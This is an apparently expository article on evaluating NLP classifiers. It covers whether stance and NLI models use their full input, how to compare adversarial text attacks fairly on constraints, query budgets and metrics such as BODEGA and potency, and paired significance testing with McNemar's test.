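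Kaushal and colleagues had instead attributed the strong target-oblivious scores on this data set to the very negative tone of most denials. Li and Scarton doubt that tone explains much. They found that 57% of the denials in the training data were negative, but so were 47% of the supporting tweets and 46% of the comments. Only 9% of all the negative tweets were denials.

The annotation makes it possible to score the two kinds of reply separately. The table gives weighted F2 for BERTweet and for a prompted LLaMA model, with the last two columns covering direct replies to the source:

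| Classifier | Full test set | Target needed | Target not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, reply only | 0.477 | 0.346 | 0.749 |
| BERTweet, source and reply | 0.435 | 0.329 | 0.635 |
| LLaMA, reply only | 0.256 | 0.227 | 0.319 |
| LLaMA, source and reply | 0.419 | 0.318 | 0.685 |

As expected, the target-oblivious BERTweet did well mainly on replies that can be classified without the target. Surprisingly, the target-aware version was no better on the replies that do require it. Similarly, three of the four systems that read the conversation did not correctly classify any of the target-dependent supporting or denying replies that the target-oblivious BERTweet had missed.

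Li and Scarton then tested directly whether the target-aware BERTweet used the source. They *masked* the source by replacing it with a blank space, or *shuffled* the sources so that each reply appeared with a tweet about another rumour. These are the percentages of predictions that stayed the same:

| Change to the source | Target needed? | Support | Deny | Query | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
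| Masked | Yes | 40.3 | 69.9 | 98.7 | 85.7 |
| Masked | No | 43.0 | 90.8 | 98.7 | 89.0 |
| Shuffled | Yes | 54.1 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Shuffled | No | 57.7 | 94.9 | 97.3 | 83.1 |

(The columns seem to refer to the labels the classifier predicted, since the annotators found no comments that could do without the target.)

Where the annotation shows that people don't need the source, a good classifier should keep its "deny" label. Where people do need it, 69.9% of the denials stayed the same after masking and 82.9% after shuffling, so the classifier had based most of these answers on the reply. Supports depended on the source far more. The target-aware BERTweet also had a small advantage on supports among target-dependent replies, with an F2 of 0.313 against 0.294.

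Masking leaves a blank source, which is unlike anything in the training data, so a changed prediction may be caused by the blank itself rather than by the missing information. That could be why masking changed more denials and supports than shuffling did. Shuffled sources look normal, but the correct label is less certain because a reply that makes sense only with its own rumour should become a comment, while "Fake news!!" remains a denial.

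The percentages for queries are weak evidence either way. Li and Scarton point out that the annotators missed many queries because the wording was uninformative, as in "WHAT?", although a classifier can learn that a question mark usually means a query. A classifier can therefore label some of the replies in the "target needed" group correctly without the target.

### Training a classifier to use the target

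Li and Scarton's own remedy combines a target-oblivious classifier with a target-aware one that learns mostly from the texts the first finds hard. If p is the probability that the target-oblivious classifier gives to the correct label, the weight of the text in training is:

weight = 1 − p

A reply like "Fake news!!", with a p of perhaps 0.95, then gets a weight of 0.05. The combined system raised weighted F2 from 0.477 to 0.510 on the full test set and from 0.346 to 0.396 on the replies that need the target. Without the weights, the score on the full set was 0.458. The target-aware part also compares the source and the reply more explicitly, and removing that component lowered the score to 0.438.

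*Stanceformer* (Garg and Caragea, 2024) instead changes the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on every other token. It adds a constant to the attention scores between the tokens of the target. This raised BERT's F1 by 0.3 to 1.1 points on three stance data sets. It raised the F1 of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model by 6.5 points on one data set but only 0.5 on another.

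The added constant affects only how the target's tokens influence each other, not how the target influences the text's tokens. A better F1 score therefore doesn't prove that the model relates the text to the target more closely. Running the masking test before and after the change would check this more directly.

### What a partial-input baseline shows

A target-oblivious classifier is a *partial-input baseline*, a model that receives only part of the input the task is supposed to require. Poliak and colleagues introduced the idea in NLI in 2018. They trained a model on the hypotheses alone, and it beat always choosing the most common label by 35 points on SNLI, a large NLI data set. Many researchers concluded that models trained on such data learn shortcuts instead of reasoning about the two sentences.

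Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that a model given the full input doesn't necessarily ignore part of it just because a model given only the other part does well. Similarly, a person who sees only half of each example has to rely on giveaway cues, but a person who sees the whole example may still do the task properly, even if they learned it from examples containing those cues. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model does the same.

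They trained one RoBERTa model on only the hypotheses in SNLI and another on both sentences. The first got 70% right and the second got 91%. They then picked test items that the hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had got right, because these were likely to contain cues. For each item, they rewrote the premise by hand to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was.

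One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, which makes the hypothesis false, and the new premise put her on the ox in the Sahara, which makes it true. A model that looks only at the hypothesis has to give the same answer both times. The table shows how often the full-input RoBERTa gave the new label, with 50 items for each kind of change:

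| Original label | New label: entailment (%) | New label: neutral (%) | New label: contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

RoBERTa used the premise in most cases. Srikanth and Rudinger got similar results, 75% and 76%, on 300 items from a related task in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A bag-of-words model given the full input got only 16% and 24% right on the two sets, so simple word cues in the new premises can't explain RoBERTa's success.

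The 42% is an exception, even with a margin of error of about 14 points. Across all six kinds of change, RoBERTa averaged 73% accuracy on the edited items, compared with 91% on the ordinary test items. Some of that drop in accuracy could come from cues in the hypothesis that still led the model to predict the old label, and some from the edited items being harder in other ways.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning sign, but not proof, that the full-input model ignores the rest of the input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the approach to more tasks and data sets, and to language models that learn from examples in the prompt. The results were more mixed, and how much the models relied on partial-input cues depended on the task and the data.

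A data set can still contain other shortcuts when a partial-input baseline scores badly, as Feng and colleagues observed in 2019 (cited by Srikanth and Rudinger). tWT–WT probably has one. About half of its pairs are "unrelated", and many of these combine a tweet with a merger it doesn't mention. A classifier could label them correctly by checking whether the company names match, without understanding any stance. A target-oblivious baseline could not reveal this shortcut, because the check requires both inputs.

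### Removing the target from a prompt

The effect of removing the target is harder to interpret for a prompted language model than for a fine-tuned classifier. The usual prompt is a question about the stance towards a particular target, so removing the target changes the question, and the model may choose its own target. *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* (2024) describes a case in which the official target was "permit to carry gun" and GPT-4o chose "gun control". The correct stance towards "gun control" would be wrong for the official target.

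Li and Scarton's LLaMA results illustrate the difficulty. On denials that people could recognise without the source, LLaMA's F2 was 0.714 with the source and 0.093 without it. The target-oblivious BERTweet, which was trained on labelled replies, reached 0.894. The replies therefore contained the necessary information, and LLaMA probably scored low without the source because it had neither the rumour nor training on labelled replies to establish what "deny" referred to.

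High scores on stance benchmarks don't show that a model uses the target, even for recent models. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Jev and others on two data sets. GPT-5.6 had the highest macro-F1 of the prompted models on both, with 78.1 on English texts and 73.6 on Chinese conversations. Every model received the target, so there are no scores without the target to compare these with.

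Another option is to add information about the target, because this leaves the question intact. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a short description of the target as well as its name. With no examples in the prompt, this raised average macro-F1 by 3.5 points on WT–WT and 5.1 on SemEval-2016, a set of political tweets. It made little difference on German tweets about Covid measures, where the average fell by 0.4 points.

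Extra text alone probably does not explain the gains. When Beck and colleagues added a description of the target *in the context of the tweet*, written by the same model under the same length limit, the scores fell by 3.6 and 2.2 points on the same two data sets. But the effects varied a lot between models. A description of an unrelated target would be a better control because it would test whether its content matters.

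In recent work on NLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that language models given only the hypotheses kept 26% to 51% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI. But when given both sentences, all eight of their models got at least 93% right on new items written without the best-known cues. Like Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa, these models could do well on some items without the premise and could also use the premise when an item required it.

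Removing an input may also do little to reduce performance if the model has already learned the relevant facts elsewhere. In their tests on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without any evidence. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording did not reveal the answers. The models had probably already learned much of the biomedicine. A language model could similarly recognise a slogan and infer which side the people who use it take, without having learned any shortcut from the stance data set.

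### Swapping the target

Swapping the target for another one with a known correct label avoids most of these difficulties, because the prompt still makes sense and the text stays the same. *Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework* (Liu, Yap and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the tweet "I believe in SCIENCE. I wear a mask for YOUR PROTECTION." The correct label is favour for the target "wear a mask", against for "covid is a hoax" and none for "CD Disk". One classifier in the paper answered "favour" for "wear a mask", but also for "no mask activity" and "CD Disk".

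An unrelated target like "CD Disk" is easy to find, but it tests only whether the classifier detects that the text is about something else. A target that reverses the stance is a harder test. The tester has to choose it carefully, because closely related targets, such as "permit to carry gun" and "gun control", can have opposite labels. People should label the new pairs, just as they would check edited texts.

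Swapping a name inside the text needs even more care, because the swap could create a false statement and the model might react to the error. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), which replaces one politician with another, therefore excludes sentences that mention events or unique roles that would identify the original person. It also excludes sentences with a second person whose relationship to the first is too specific.

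If swapping the target changes the answer, the target has an effect, but this doesn't show that the classifier relates it to the text. A language model might instead answer from a bias for or against the target. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, found signs of this in two older models, GPT-3.5 and a Llama-2 model. For each target, they calculated the share of texts with each label that the model classified correctly, then the standard deviation of these shares. On SemEval-2016, the standard deviation averaged 22.6 points for GPT-3.5. Telling the model to judge by the text and not by its own attitude to the target lowered this to only 21.9.

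This measure doesn't isolate an attitude to the target, because a model that leaned towards "against" on every target would also get a high value. The researchers did find that the lean differed from target to target, but so did the texts. It is better to cross two texts with two targets, for example:

| Text | Target: requiring masks on buses | Target: abolishing the mask rule on buses |
|---|---|---|
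| "Masks on buses save lives, so keep the rule." | Favour | Against |
| "Masks on buses do nothing, so drop the rule." | Against | Favour |

A classifier that uses only the text gives the same answer across each row, and one that uses only the target gives the same answer down each column, so either gets at most two of the four right. Getting three or four right requires using both inputs or guessing luckily. A classifier that picks one of three labels at random has a 1 in 81 chance of getting all four right.

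A classifier that gets only two right may still use the target but handle "abolishing" incorrectly. The tester can check for this by adding reworded targets with the same meaning, such as "getting rid of the mask rule on buses". If the classifier often gives different answers for the two wordings, its errors may come from the wording rather than a failure to use the target.

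## Comparing attacks on equal terms

Dozens of published attacks can be used to test a stance or sentiment classifier, but their published success rates are a poor guide to which is strongest. An attack may have a higher rate because it has a better search method, allows edits that others prohibit, uses more queries, or was built against the same model it was tested on. A fair comparison therefore fixes the constraints on edits, the query budget, and the model used to build the attack.

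### The same constraints

TextFooler had higher reported success rates than the genetic attack, but it also had looser constraints, so the higher rates don't by themselves show that its search method was better. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler required a similarity of 0.5 between the old word and the new one (its own paper gives 0.7), while the genetic attack required 0.75.

To separate the two explanations, they ran each search method with TextFooler's constraints and again with TFAdjusted's stricter ones. They attacked BERT on 1,000 single sentences from film reviews.

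| Constraints | Search method | Success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1 | 18.9 | 77.0 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0 | 17.2 | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6 | 11.1 | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search had the higher success rate in both comparisons, so TextFooler's published lead came from its looser constraints. Switching the search method changed the success rate by 1.4 points in one comparison and 3.9 in the other, far less than switching the constraints did.

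The genetic search's lead is less certain, because 1.4 points is at most 14 of the 1,000 sentences. Elsewhere the paper reports a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler on the same data set, 4.5 points lower than in this table, so other details of the setup may affect the success rate as much as the search method does.

The genetic search used 42 times as many queries as the greedy search with TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many with the stricter ones. Under the stricter constraints, the greedy search needed fewer queries because fewer candidates were left to try. The genetic search needed more, probably because most searches failed and ran to the last round. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search used about 81,000 additional queries for each additional success.

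This experiment holds the attacks to the same constraints but not to the same query budget. It shows that the genetic search finds slightly more edits when queries are unlimited. With only 77 queries per text, the search might not finish its first round.

### Accuracy, edit size and queries

Attacks can also differ in how much of the text they change. Singh and colleagues compared their genetic attack GAversary with BAE and with A2T, which uses gradients to decide which words to replace and takes the replacements from counter-fitted embeddings. These are the results against BERT, which originally got 84.2% of the film reviews and 95.1% of the news stories right:

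| Data set | Attack | Accuracy under attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | A2T | 59.8 | 12.0 | 0.87 | 18 |
| Film reviews | BAE | 36.5 | 13.7 | 0.85 | 63 |
| Film reviews | GAversary | 19.5 | 20.7 | 0.84 | 133 |
| News stories | A2T | 82.9 | 7.7 | 0.91 | 27 |
| News stories | BAE | 81.6 | 7.3 | 0.93 | 123 |
| News stories | GAversary | 73.2 | 12.3 | 0.88 | 218 |

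On film reviews, GAversary did the most damage and A2T the least, but the ranking is reversed on each of the other three measures. GAversary flipped 77% of the originally correct answers, BAE 57% and A2T 29%. Compared with BAE, GAversary used about twice as many queries and changed about 50% more words. Which attack is best depends on the tester's or attacker's limits on measures such as these.

On news stories, BAE beat A2T on accuracy, words changed and similarity. It did worse only on queries, needing more than four times as many.

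A2T needs only 18 queries partly because it uses gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. Query counts are also a poor measure of running time. Against WordCNN, an older and smaller classifier, GAversary made 92 queries per review and finished in 66 seconds, while BAE made 59 and took 666 seconds. BAE probably spent most of that time running BERT to suggest replacement words. A spammer facing a limit on submissions will care about queries, while a developer testing their own model will care more about time.

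Average edit size can mislead if it covers only an attack's successes. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on 50 easy texts by changing one word in each. Attack B does the same and also fools it on 30 harder texts by changing four words in each. B's average is 2.1 words and A's is 1, although B did at least as well as A on every text. A better comparison uses only the texts where both attacks succeeded.

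GAversary's constraints are also looser than BAE's. A fairer test would combine GAversary's search with BAE's constraints and count an attack on a text as failed if it needs more than, say, 100 queries or changes more than 15% of the words. Papers should state such limits precisely, along with the other settings. Singh and colleagues give GAversary's population as 60 texts in one place and 20 in another, and someone repeating the experiment with the wrong number could get quite different query counts.

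### Curves over a budget

A limit of 100 queries is arbitrary, and a different limit could change the winner. A *budget curve* avoids this problem by showing accuracy under attack for every budget. If N is the number of test texts, the accuracy at a budget of b queries is:

A(b) = (originally correct texts that the attack has not flipped within b queries) / N

The tester usually needs only one long run of each attack, with a record of how many queries each success took. (An attack that plans its search around the budget needs a separate run for every budget.) Here is an invented example with 100 texts, of which the classifier originally gets 90 right:

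| Queries allowed per text | Accuracy under greedy attack (%) | Accuracy under genetic attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 50 | 60 | 85 |
| 100 | 40 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 45 |
| 5,000 | 35 | 25 |

The greedy attack is stronger than the genetic attack up to 1,000 queries but weaker at 5,000. A paper that reported only one of these rows could make either attack look stronger, depending on the row.

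Small budgets can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts instead of labelling them, including a retriever, which scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. They trained a second version of the retriever on texts with typos and with duplicated, deleted or reordered words, so that such edits would not raise a passage's score. They then attacked both versions by making many such edits to irrelevant passages, and counted an attack as successful when the edited passage ranked first.

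| Training | Success of small search (%) | Success of large search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.16 | 99.66 |
| Adversarial | 9.28 | 78.01 |

The small search tried up to 64 candidates in each of 128 steps, and the large one up to 256 in each of 512 steps. With the small search, adversarial training seems to stop almost nine tenths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but with the large search it stops only about a fifth.

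The training did make successful attacks take longer. The large search needed an average of 63 steps against the ordinary retriever and 263 against the adversarially trained one. The second average would be higher if Tamber and colleagues had not counted every failed attack as 512 steps.

A very large budget can also hide differences. When the same researchers used gradients to choose the replacements, the large search had a 100% success rate against every version of the retriever. The average number of steps still varied, from 16 for the ordinary version to 24 for one that combined several kinds of adversarial training.

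These models are not classifiers, and an irrelevant passage stays irrelevant however badly the attack garbles it. One of the successful attacks made 407 edits and left much of the passage as gibberish. That many edits to a film review would probably leave it with no clear sentiment, so a search attack on a classifier needs a limit on edit size as well as on queries.

Accuracy can also be plotted against edit size, as is common for image classifiers, where edit size measures how much the pixel values change. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) points out that an attack may do well at one edit size and badly at another, so its success rate at a single size is a poor guide to its general performance. The paper's benchmark, AttackBench, gives each attack the same number of queries and plots its curve. It then combines the best results of all the attacks into a single lower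 curve and scores each attack by how close it comes to that curve. A score of 100% means that no other tested attack did better at any edit size, though an untested one might.

For text, the horizontal axis could show the share of words changed. This would be a rougher measure than those used for images, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review, while changing ten others can leave it intact.

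AttackBench also shows that implementations of the same attack can perform very differently, so the attack's name is not enough to identify it. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Restarts should count towards the budget, because each one gives the attack another chance to succeed.

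### The BODEGA score

Equal constraints require a threshold for how much an edit may change, and it is hard to find one that suits both a tweet and a long news article. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* proposes scoring the similarity instead of setting a minimum. For each text, the BODEGA score is the product of three numbers:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

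*Confusion* is 1 if the attack changed the predicted label and 0 if it didn't. *Semantic similarity* comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 to 1. *Character similarity* is based on the smallest number of characters that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

character similarity = 1 − (number of character changes / length of the longer text)

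The score of an attack is the average over all texts, with 0 for each failure.

In one example, BERT-Attack changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left", and a classifier stopped labelling the sentence as propaganda. The sentence has 131 characters, and turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six single-character edits, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or 0.95. If the BLEURT semantic similarity were 0.80 (an invented figure), the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

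The table shows some of the results, averaged over four attacked models. DeepWordBug changes single characters, and SCPN paraphrases whole sentences. The two similarity columns cover only the texts whose label changed.

| Task | Attack | Labels changed (%) | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news articles | BERT-Attack | 90 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |
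| Biased news articles | DeepWordBug | 33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 391 |
| Biased news articles | SCPN | 82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Propaganda sentences | Genetic | 84 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 887 |
| Propaganda sentences | BERT-Attack | 72 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Propaganda sentences | SCPN | 54 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 12 |

SCPN had one of the highest rates of changed labels on news articles and used by far the fewest queries, but its character similarity of 0.02 suggests that it replaced whole articles with short fragments. Its BODEGA score is rightly about zero.

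The score excludes the number of queries, which the researchers report separately because query limits vary so much between services. For propaganda, the genetic attack scores only 0.03 higher than BERT-Attack but uses nearly 12 times as many queries, so most attackers would prefer BERT-Attack.

An edit can have a high BODEGA score and still be invalid. The researchers read BERT-Attack's 20 highest-scoring edits for each of four tasks, all made against an older type of neural network. In 14 of the 80, the edit changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of these came from the rumour task and five from the fact-checking task. One edit made a true claim false by changing a single character, turning "1986 film" into "1987 film". The score also penalises good paraphrases that change most of the characters.

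"Confusion" also differs slightly from success as defined for most attacks, because any change of label counted in the tests above, including one from a wrong answer to the right one.

### Potency

Another approach is to discount an attack for the bad examples in a human-checked sample, much as the corrected success rate does. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, call the result *potency*. If c is the share of edited texts that are grammatical and have the right label, then:

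potency = c × average over all tested systems of (1 − score)

The tests covered four of the best systems from the 2018 FEVER fact-checking contest and two simpler baselines. Each system had to find evidence for or against a claim in Wikipedia, then label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A system's score is the share of claims it labeled correctly, with correct evidence where evidence was required.

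One attack replaced words with entries from WordNet and paraphrased the result by machine translation. The systems failed on 65.64% of its claims, but only 34.0% of a checked sample were correct, so its potency was:

0.340 × 65.64% = 22.32%

The researchers also wrote 61 rules by hand, such as one that turns "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". Some of the rules negated the claim and reversed its label. The systems failed slightly less often on these claims, 63.16% of the time, but 89.5% of the sample were correct:

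0.895 × 63.16% = 56.53%

The correction reverses the ranking of the two attacks. It multiplies the share of claims that are correct by the share that are misclassified, which assumes that the systems fail equally often on correct and incorrect claims. This is doubtful, because a system that answers a wrongly labelled claim properly is marked as wrong. The hand-written rules still rank higher without this assumption, since the share of claims that are both correct and misclassified must lie between 53% and 63% for the rules and between 0% and 34% for the paraphrases.

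Even unedited claims have a potency of 43.46%, because the formula measures the shortfall from a perfect score and so includes errors that the systems make without any attack. The paraphrase attack had a lower potency than the unedited claims. To measure the effect of an edit, a tester should compare each edited claim with its original.

### Attacks built on the attacked model, and attacks built elsewhere

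TextFooler, BAE and the genetic attack are *model-specific* because they build each edit by querying the attacked model. A *model-independent* attack uses edits fixed in advance or built against another model. Examples include Naik and colleagues' tautologies and the Polish typos that Chrabąszcz and colleagues placed using their own small model.

A model-specific attack tests how badly a model can fail when someone searches for its particular weaknesses, so the texts differ from model to model. A model-independent attack uses the same texts for every model, which makes models easier to compare but may miss weaknesses particular to one of them.

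Comparisons between the two kinds often depend heavily on the budget. Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul (2021), in *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models*, trained a small language model to identify the important words in a text and replaced up to three of them with near-synonyms. They kept up to 20 edited versions of each text, all made without querying the attacked model, and then tried them on BERT, XLNet and an older neural network. TextFooler and the genetic attack also got a budget of 20. These are the drops in BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI, which was 82.7% before the attacks:

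| Attack | Average drop over all candidates (points) | Drop if any candidate may succeed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.21 | 26.58 |
| Genetic | 1.11 | 23.79 |
| Model-independent attack | 21.07 | 56.70 |

The researchers emphasise the first column, where their attack is more than 15 times as effective as the others, but in the second column it is only about twice as effective. The second column is the fairer comparison because an attacker needs only one edit that works. Most of the candidates that a search attack tries fail, since many are only steps towards a finished edit.

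A budget of 20 queries also suits some attacks better than others. If the queries TextFooler uses to rank words count toward the budget, a 15-word sentence takes 16 of the 20 before the attack replaces a word. The genetic attack normally starts with 60 copies of the sentence, more than 20 queries can test. With several thousand queries, both attacks would probably do much better, while the model-independent attack would still have only its 20 candidates.

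The model-independent attack requires data and computation that the query count doesn't include. Chauhan and colleagues needed up to 10,000 texts from the same or similar data to train their language model, and for each sentence they sampled 600 combinations of replacements and ranked them offline. An attacker without such data couldn't run this attack. A fair comparison should therefore list what each attacker knows about the training data as well as how many queries the attack uses.

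### Source model and tested model

The clearest way to see how much an attack depends on one model is to test its edits on several. Thorne and colleagues did this with a method that looks for small replacement rules, such as "movie" to "film", that often change a model's answers. They derived two sets of rules from NSMN, the winner of the contest, using either 9,999 claims or a sample of 1,000. Another set came from a classifier for film reviews, and the hand-written rules came from patterns in the training data, without any model. Each row in the table is a source of edits, and the other columns give the scores of the tested models:

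| Source of the edits | NSMN (%) | Transformer (%) | HexaF (%) | Enhanced ESIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN, all 9,999 claims | 47.85 | 58.26 | 50.15 | 46.75 |
| NSMN, 1,000 claims | 53.35 | 62.66 | 55.06 | 48.05 |
| Sentiment classifier | 64.56 | 68.67 | 62.86 | 62.26 |
| No model, hand-written rules | 48.85 | 56.36 | 45.25 | 31.53 |

The rules from NSMN hurt NSMN most, but most of the effect carried over to the other systems. Compared with the rules from the sentiment classifier, they lowered NSMN's score by 16.7 points, Enhanced ESIM's by 15.5, HexaF's by 12.7 and the Transformer system's by 10.4. If they exploited weaknesses that only NSMN has, the gap between NSMN and the other systems should be much larger.

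Querying NSMN also gave the attack little advantage over writing rules by hand. The hand-written rules lowered NSMN's score almost as far and did more damage to the other three systems. They were also much quicker to apply, since deriving rules from all 9,999 claims took more than two months of computing. Only 62.5% of the claims from that search were correct, so the attack's true effect is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

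A row also shouldn't be used to rank the tested models without checking their answers. The Transformer system has the highest score in every row, although it had the lowest of these four in the contest. On claims edited by the hand-written rules, it often answered that there was not enough information. This answer needs no evidence, so a system that defaults to it when it finds no suitable evidence can gain points without interpreting the edited claim any better.

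### Test sets made of one model's errors

Some researchers save the texts that fooled one model and use them to test others. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains why the resulting scores are easy to misread. If a test set consists only of texts that one model gets wrong, that model scores 0% by construction, even if it is excellent overall. Similar models will also do badly, whatever their ability.

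Suppose three classifiers label a pool of 100,000 texts. Classifier A makes 1,000 errors, and a researcher turns these into a test set:

| Classifier | Accuracy on the whole pool (%) | Accuracy on A's errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 0 |
| B, which shares half of its 1,000 errors with A | 99 | 50 |
| C, whose errors are unrelated to A's | 90 | 90 |

C makes ten times as many errors as A or B, yet it seems to be the most robust of the three.

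A careful person could also score 0% on such a test set if it contained only examples where that person disagreed with the majority label. Annotators disagree on many language tasks because the answers are a matter of judgement, but any answer that differs from the majority label is marked wrong. Bowman therefore considers absolute scores on such sets meaningless as measures of ability, and criticises papers that cite low scores on ANLI as proof that language models ignore negation.

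The successful outputs of a search attack are biased against the model it attacked. If RoBERTa is tested on the edits with which TextFooler fooled BERT, BERT scores 0% and RoBERTa can only score the same or higher, so the comparison doesn't show which model is more robust. The word-level part of AdvGLUE is similarly unfair to the three models that its developers used to select the edits.

Whether these sets can still *rank* models fairly is a largely separate question, for which Bowman cites Phang and colleagues (2021), among others. The example above suggests that the answer depends on which models are ranked. A should certainly be excluded, and B is at a disadvantage because it resembles A. Two models that resemble A equally could be compared on A's errors, but it is hard to know in advance how similar their errors are to A's.

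One way to treat two classifiers equally is to test each on the other's errors. If A makes a errors in a pool, C makes c errors, and they share s of them, then:

A's accuracy on C's errors = 1 − s/c

C's accuracy on A's errors = 1 − s/a

In the example, A makes 1,000 errors, C makes 10,000, and they share 100. A therefore scores 99% on C's errors and C scores 90% on A's, which ranks them correctly. This works only if both sets contain all the errors from the same pool or a random sample of them. People who write texts to fool a model don't sample at random, and a strong search attack finds more of the errors in its pool than a weak one.

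### When fixed test sets go stale

Another solution is to use a fixed set of edits that none of the compared models influenced. Such sets become less useful over time, because developers may train new models on similar examples, and edits aimed at the weaknesses of old models can miss those of new ones.

Bowman gives figures for a well-known set from 2017, in which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages of SQuAD, a reading test for language models. The F1 scores rose quickly over the next two years:

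| Model | Year | Original questions | With distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

The gap shrank from 42 points to 20. Bowman points out that later papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current models. But the smaller gap doesn't show that the newer models were robust in general. They may have become better at ignoring distracting sentences while still having weaknesses that nobody was looking for in 2017.

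To find newer weaknesses, evaluators need to attack each new model afresh, with the same constraints and budget as before. The BODEGA experiments included fresh attacks on each of four models, though without a limit on queries, and showed that Gemma was easier to attack than BERT on fact checking. A test set made of BERT's errors would have hidden this, because BERT would have scored 0% on it and Gemma could not have scored lower.

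## Testing one drop in accuracy with paired statistics

Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 85% to 79% when a tester edits 1,000 texts by a fixed rule. Another 1,000 texts from the same source would have given a somewhat different drop, so the tester needs to know how much of the 6 points could be due to chance. A *significance test* calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large (the *p-value*). A *95% confidence interval* gives a range that should contain the true drop in about 95% of such studies.

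The two versions of a text form a pair, because whatever makes the original easy or hard usually affects the edited version too. The tester should therefore count what happened to each text:

| | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the edit | 750 | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong before the edit | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

The 860 texts with the same result in both versions contribute nothing to the drop. The other 140 are the discordant pairs, so 14% of the texts switched between correct and incorrect, producing a net loss of 6 points.

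### McNemar's test

Let b be the number of texts that went from correct to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to correct. If the edit has no effect on accuracy, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, and b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. With 140 tosses, the expected number of heads is 70 and the standard deviation is √140 / 2, or 5.9. The observed 100 is 30 more than expected, which is 5.1 standard deviations. In general:

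z = (b − (b + c)/2) / (√(b + c) / 2) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The statistic that Quinn McNemar proposed in 1947 is the square of this:

z² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (100 − 40)² / 140 = 25.7

Without a real effect, this number would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of tests and reach 25.7 in fewer than one in a million. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives a version that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, to account for counts being whole numbers. Here that lowers the result to 24.9.

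The test doesn't show how large the drop is. For that, score each text 1 if the edit broke it, −1 if the edit repaired it and 0 otherwise. The average score is the drop, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, where n is the number of texts:

standard error = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n = √(0.14 − 0.0036) / √1000 = 1.17 points

The 95% interval is 6.0 ± 1.96 × 1.17, or about 3.7 to 8.3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired standard error whenever two models answer the same questions. It works equally well when one model classifies two versions of each text.

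*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) calls it a mistake to use a t-test on right-or-wrong results, but Miller's method is nearly the same as a paired t-test over the texts. The disagreement hardly matters with 1,000 texts. Dividing the 6.0-point drop by its standard error of 1.17 points gives 5.1, and McNemar's test gives the same value.

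### What an unpaired test would miss

An unpaired test treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples of texts. With 0.82 as the average accuracy, it gives:

z = (0.85 − 0.79) / √(2 × 0.82 × 0.18 / 1000) = 3.5

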